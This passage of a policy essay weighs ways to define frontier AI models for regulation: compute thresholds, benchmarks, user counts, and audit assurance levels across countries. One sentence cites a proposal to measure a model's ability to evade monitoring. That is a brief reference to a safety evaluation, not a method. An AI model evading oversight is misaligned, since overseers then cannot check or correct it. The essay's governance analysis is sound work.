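The effect of combining measures depends heavily on whether a model has to meet both conditions or only one. Suppose a compute threshold catches 70 of every 100 dangerous models, a benchmark catches 80, and their errors are independent. A law that required both would cover 56 of the dangerous models, while one that required either would cover 94. Requiring either would also cover more harmless models, which is acceptable if the first duty is only to undergo a test.

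For Heim and Koessler's sequence of a compute filter followed by capability tests to work across countries, regulators would need to agree on how to count compute near the threshold and which tests to use above it. They could still require different safeguards. Sharing the tests is the harder problem, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains information that governments would not want to publish, or perhaps even send to each other. Governments might exchange only the results, but each would then have to trust the other's testers.

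King's version would cover models that a compute threshold misses. A model would count as a frontier model if it exceeded the threshold or scored high enough on any one of several benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. This would suit efficient models, like many of Anthropic's. But someone would have to run the benchmarks on models below the compute threshold. A second, lower threshold, say 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, could determine who has to do this. A developer also would not know until after training whether its model was covered. If each country chose its own benchmarks, the same model could count as a frontier model in the United States but not in South Korea, even though its training compute is the same in both.

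Heim and Koessler suggest also using the number of users, to find the most widely used models, whose failures would affect many people. A company can easily count the users of its own service, but not those of a model whose parameters anyone can download. Each country would also have to decide whether to count users within its borders or worldwide.

Kaplan proposes tracking loss alongside three other measures: the capability of the fully trained model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The second and third address dangers that a general capability score may not reveal. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work on new models and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance. Kaplan wants independent auditors inside the laboratories to check measurements on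 models that outsiders cannot use. Most of this information would be even more sensitive than a compute total, and a foreign government would probably see only the auditors' conclusions.

The value of those conclusions would depend on how much the auditors could see. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues set as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information and cover risks across the whole company. Allies with similar laws might accept each other's audits at that level. Rival governments would have reason to demand the fourth, at which auditors can rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider neither the third nor the fourth feasible yet.
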